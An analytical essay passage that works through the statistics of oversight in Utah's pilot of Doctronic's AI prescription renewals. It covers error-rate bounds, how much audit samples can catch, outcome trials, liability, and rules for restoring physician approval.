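Finding no serious errors in 250 cases doesn't rule out an error rate of 1.2%. At that rate, a service with 50,000 renewals a year would make 600 serious errors, though the true rate may be far lower.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). The physicians who checked drafted messages caught a third of the errors. At that rate, reviewers could find no serious errors in 250 cases while the true rate was as high as 3.6%.

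A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one drug. Under Doctronic's original rule, 250 patients could be taking any of about 190 drugs. If five of them took apixaban and all five renewals were correct, the error rate for apixaban could still be as high as 45%. Counting by medication group is an improvement, but the agreement puts apixaban in the same group as aspirin. That group could qualify for less human review after 240 aspirin renewals and only ten apixaban renewals.

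Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has the same weakness. If only ten of its first 100 patients need to be stopped and the app stops all ten, it might still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. The state could test this much more thoroughly with several hundred invented patients who should all be stopped, without putting anyone at risk.

An app with a long-run agreement rate of 92% has about an 18% chance of scoring at least 95 out of 100, so a score of 95 does not prove that an app's long-run rate is 95%.

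### What a monthly sample can find

In phase three, physicians see only a fraction of the renewals. If they review a share *s* of the cases and *k* cases are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If there are ten faulty cases, a 10% sample has a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement also permits, has a 40% chance. For a 10% sample to have a 95% chance, there must be 29 faulty cases.

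The reviewer must also recognise the fault. If she recognises a third of the faults she sees, her chance of finding at least one of the ten in a 10% sample falls to about 29%. Because the sample is monthly, patients may also take the wrong medicine for weeks before she looks.

Reviewing a sample of renewals is a good way to find common faults, but it is likely to miss rare, serious ones. The state could improve the sample at no extra cost by having physicians read every apixaban renewal and very few renewals for hay fever tablets. It could also have them check renewals soon after any software change, when new faults are most likely.

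### Why agreement is not an outcome

When a physician agrees with the AI, it shows that she would have made the same decision from the same information. Both can still be wrong, and their agreement doesn't show whether the patient's blood pressure came down or whether the patient had a bleed two months later.

According to the slides for the Medical Board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing these rates is a fair test of whether the AI decides as another physician would. Similar rates would offer little reassurance if physicians renew some drugs too readily, because an AI that copies them would too.

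To measure outcomes, the state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew their prescriptions the usual way. People who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier, a problem the state acknowledges in its memo. Randomly assigning volunteers to one service or the other would solve it.

The number of volunteers needed depends on how common the outcome is. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of patients with the outcome in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

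7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. If serious harm affected one patient in 1,000 under ordinary care and two in 1,000 with the AI, each group would need about 23,500 people. Doctronic's first two phases, with 1,250 patients as originally planned, could easily miss a doubling of serious harm.

Missed doses are much easier to study because they are common. If the AI cut the share of patients who run out of tablets from 30% to 20%, a study with about 290 people in each group would be enough to detect the drop. Yet the state plans to measure most benefits in later phases, and said after three months that it had no robust evidence of any benefit.

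### The cost of delayed renewals

Automating prescription renewals could benefit patients considerably. A person who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment might skip doses and raise their risk of a stroke or heart attack, according to a statement quoted by Medical Economics (2026). New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the state's memo, and about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Doctronic's AI can handle an eligible renewal in minutes, and Becker's reported a fee of $4.

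The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription causes about 30% of the problem. Doctronic could prevent far fewer than the 37,500 deaths a year you get by multiplying these figures, because Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and quicker renewals wouldn't help them much.

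Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation when a patient runs out. The refill can be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the patient must be currently using the drug and the pharmacy must have it on file. Controlled drugs are excluded. In its memo, the state cites this rule to argue that Utah already accepts renewals based on limited information. That is a fair point, but the rule also means that many patients don't need an AI to get through the next few weeks. Doctronic probably helps most when people have no regular doctor and would otherwise run out again a month later.

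Those people are also the hardest to assess, because they may have no recent medical record. According to the memo, a patient's history matters most in treating long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers. The memo still recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, because a requirement would exclude some of the people who most need the service.

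One of the memo's reasons for this choice is that a physician reviews every renewal before it goes out, which will no longer be true in phase two. The state could keep the voluntary rule while physicians approve each renewal, then require a record or a visit from anyone whose renewal the AI sends without a physician's approval. This would exclude some patients from the fastest service, but they could still get a renewal through a physician.

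### Who pays if the AI is wrong

A company that is liable for its mistakes has more reason to look for them. Under Doctronic's agreement, patients keep their right to sue, but the state's licensing division agrees not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal if the physician didn't deal directly with the patient.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that the named physician is an accountable practitioner behind every order and that licensing standards are unchanged. This is only partly true for Doctronic, because the physician might still be sued but does not face the risk to her licence that usually comes with signing.

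In May the state also found that Doctronic's terms of service included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its memo, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. According to the FAQ, companies in the pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either carry insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money.

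TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She told Marketplace that the courts haven't settled this mainly because nobody has asked them to yet. The state lists Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs, many of which patients inject, once the system has proved safe. But good results with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence of how well the AI handles injected drugs.

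### Conditions for loosening a gate

An organisation should decide what error rate it can accept for each risk tier, then collect enough cases to test whether the system meets it. Doctronic's current rule requires 250 prescriptions from each medication group, whether the group contains blood thinners or vitamins. A better rule would require more cases for medications where errors do more harm. If the state wanted to show that serious errors with blood thinners affected fewer than one renewal in 1,000, it would need 3,000 renewals in a row without one. One serious error would raise that number to about 4,700.

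Some human approval requirements should therefore stay in place indefinitely. In the earlier calculation for a company's $40,000 payments, approval was worth its cost unless the agent made fewer than one error in 14,000 payments. Showing that the error rate is that low would take about 42,000 payments without an error, or more than 11 years at ten a day. For $20 refunds, approval was worth its cost only if more than one in seven was wrong, and about 20 refunds without an error are enough to rule out an error rate that high.

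Independent reviewers should judge the cases. The company may choose and pay them only if someone else checks their work, as the Medical Board's physician will do for Nolla. Reviewers should decide each case before seeing the AI's answer and have information the AI didn't gather, such as the patient's medical record. They should also read some cases the AI refused or escalated, because needless escalations delay treatment.

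A system that reduces human review also needs a rule for restoring it. Utah can change or cancel a pilot at any time, and a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. But part 3C has no automatic return from sampling to approval in advance, so officials would have to notice a problem and decide to act while renewals continued.

The state could decide beforehand how many objections from physicians would restore mandatory physician approval. Suppose physicians review 100 renewals a month and normally object to three. A rule that restored mandatory approval after eight objections in a month would be triggered by chance in about one month in 100. If the true rate of objections rose to 10%, the rule would restore approval in the first month about 79% of the time. One confirmed serious error should restore it immediately for that group of drugs.

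Finally, a changed system needs new tests, whether the change is a new model, new instructions, a lower threshold for approval or additional drugs. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for using clinical results in the AI's training, so the system in phase three will probably differ from the one that physicians approved in phase one. Part 3C doesn't require an updated system to return to an earlier phase.

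After a small update, the company could run the new version on several thousand stored cases and have physicians examine every decision that differs from the old version's, since repeating every phase each time would be impractical. Stored cases don't contain patients' answers to questions that only the new version asks, so physicians should also approve its first live renewals. The number of renewals they review should depend on the risk tier, as it did for the original system.
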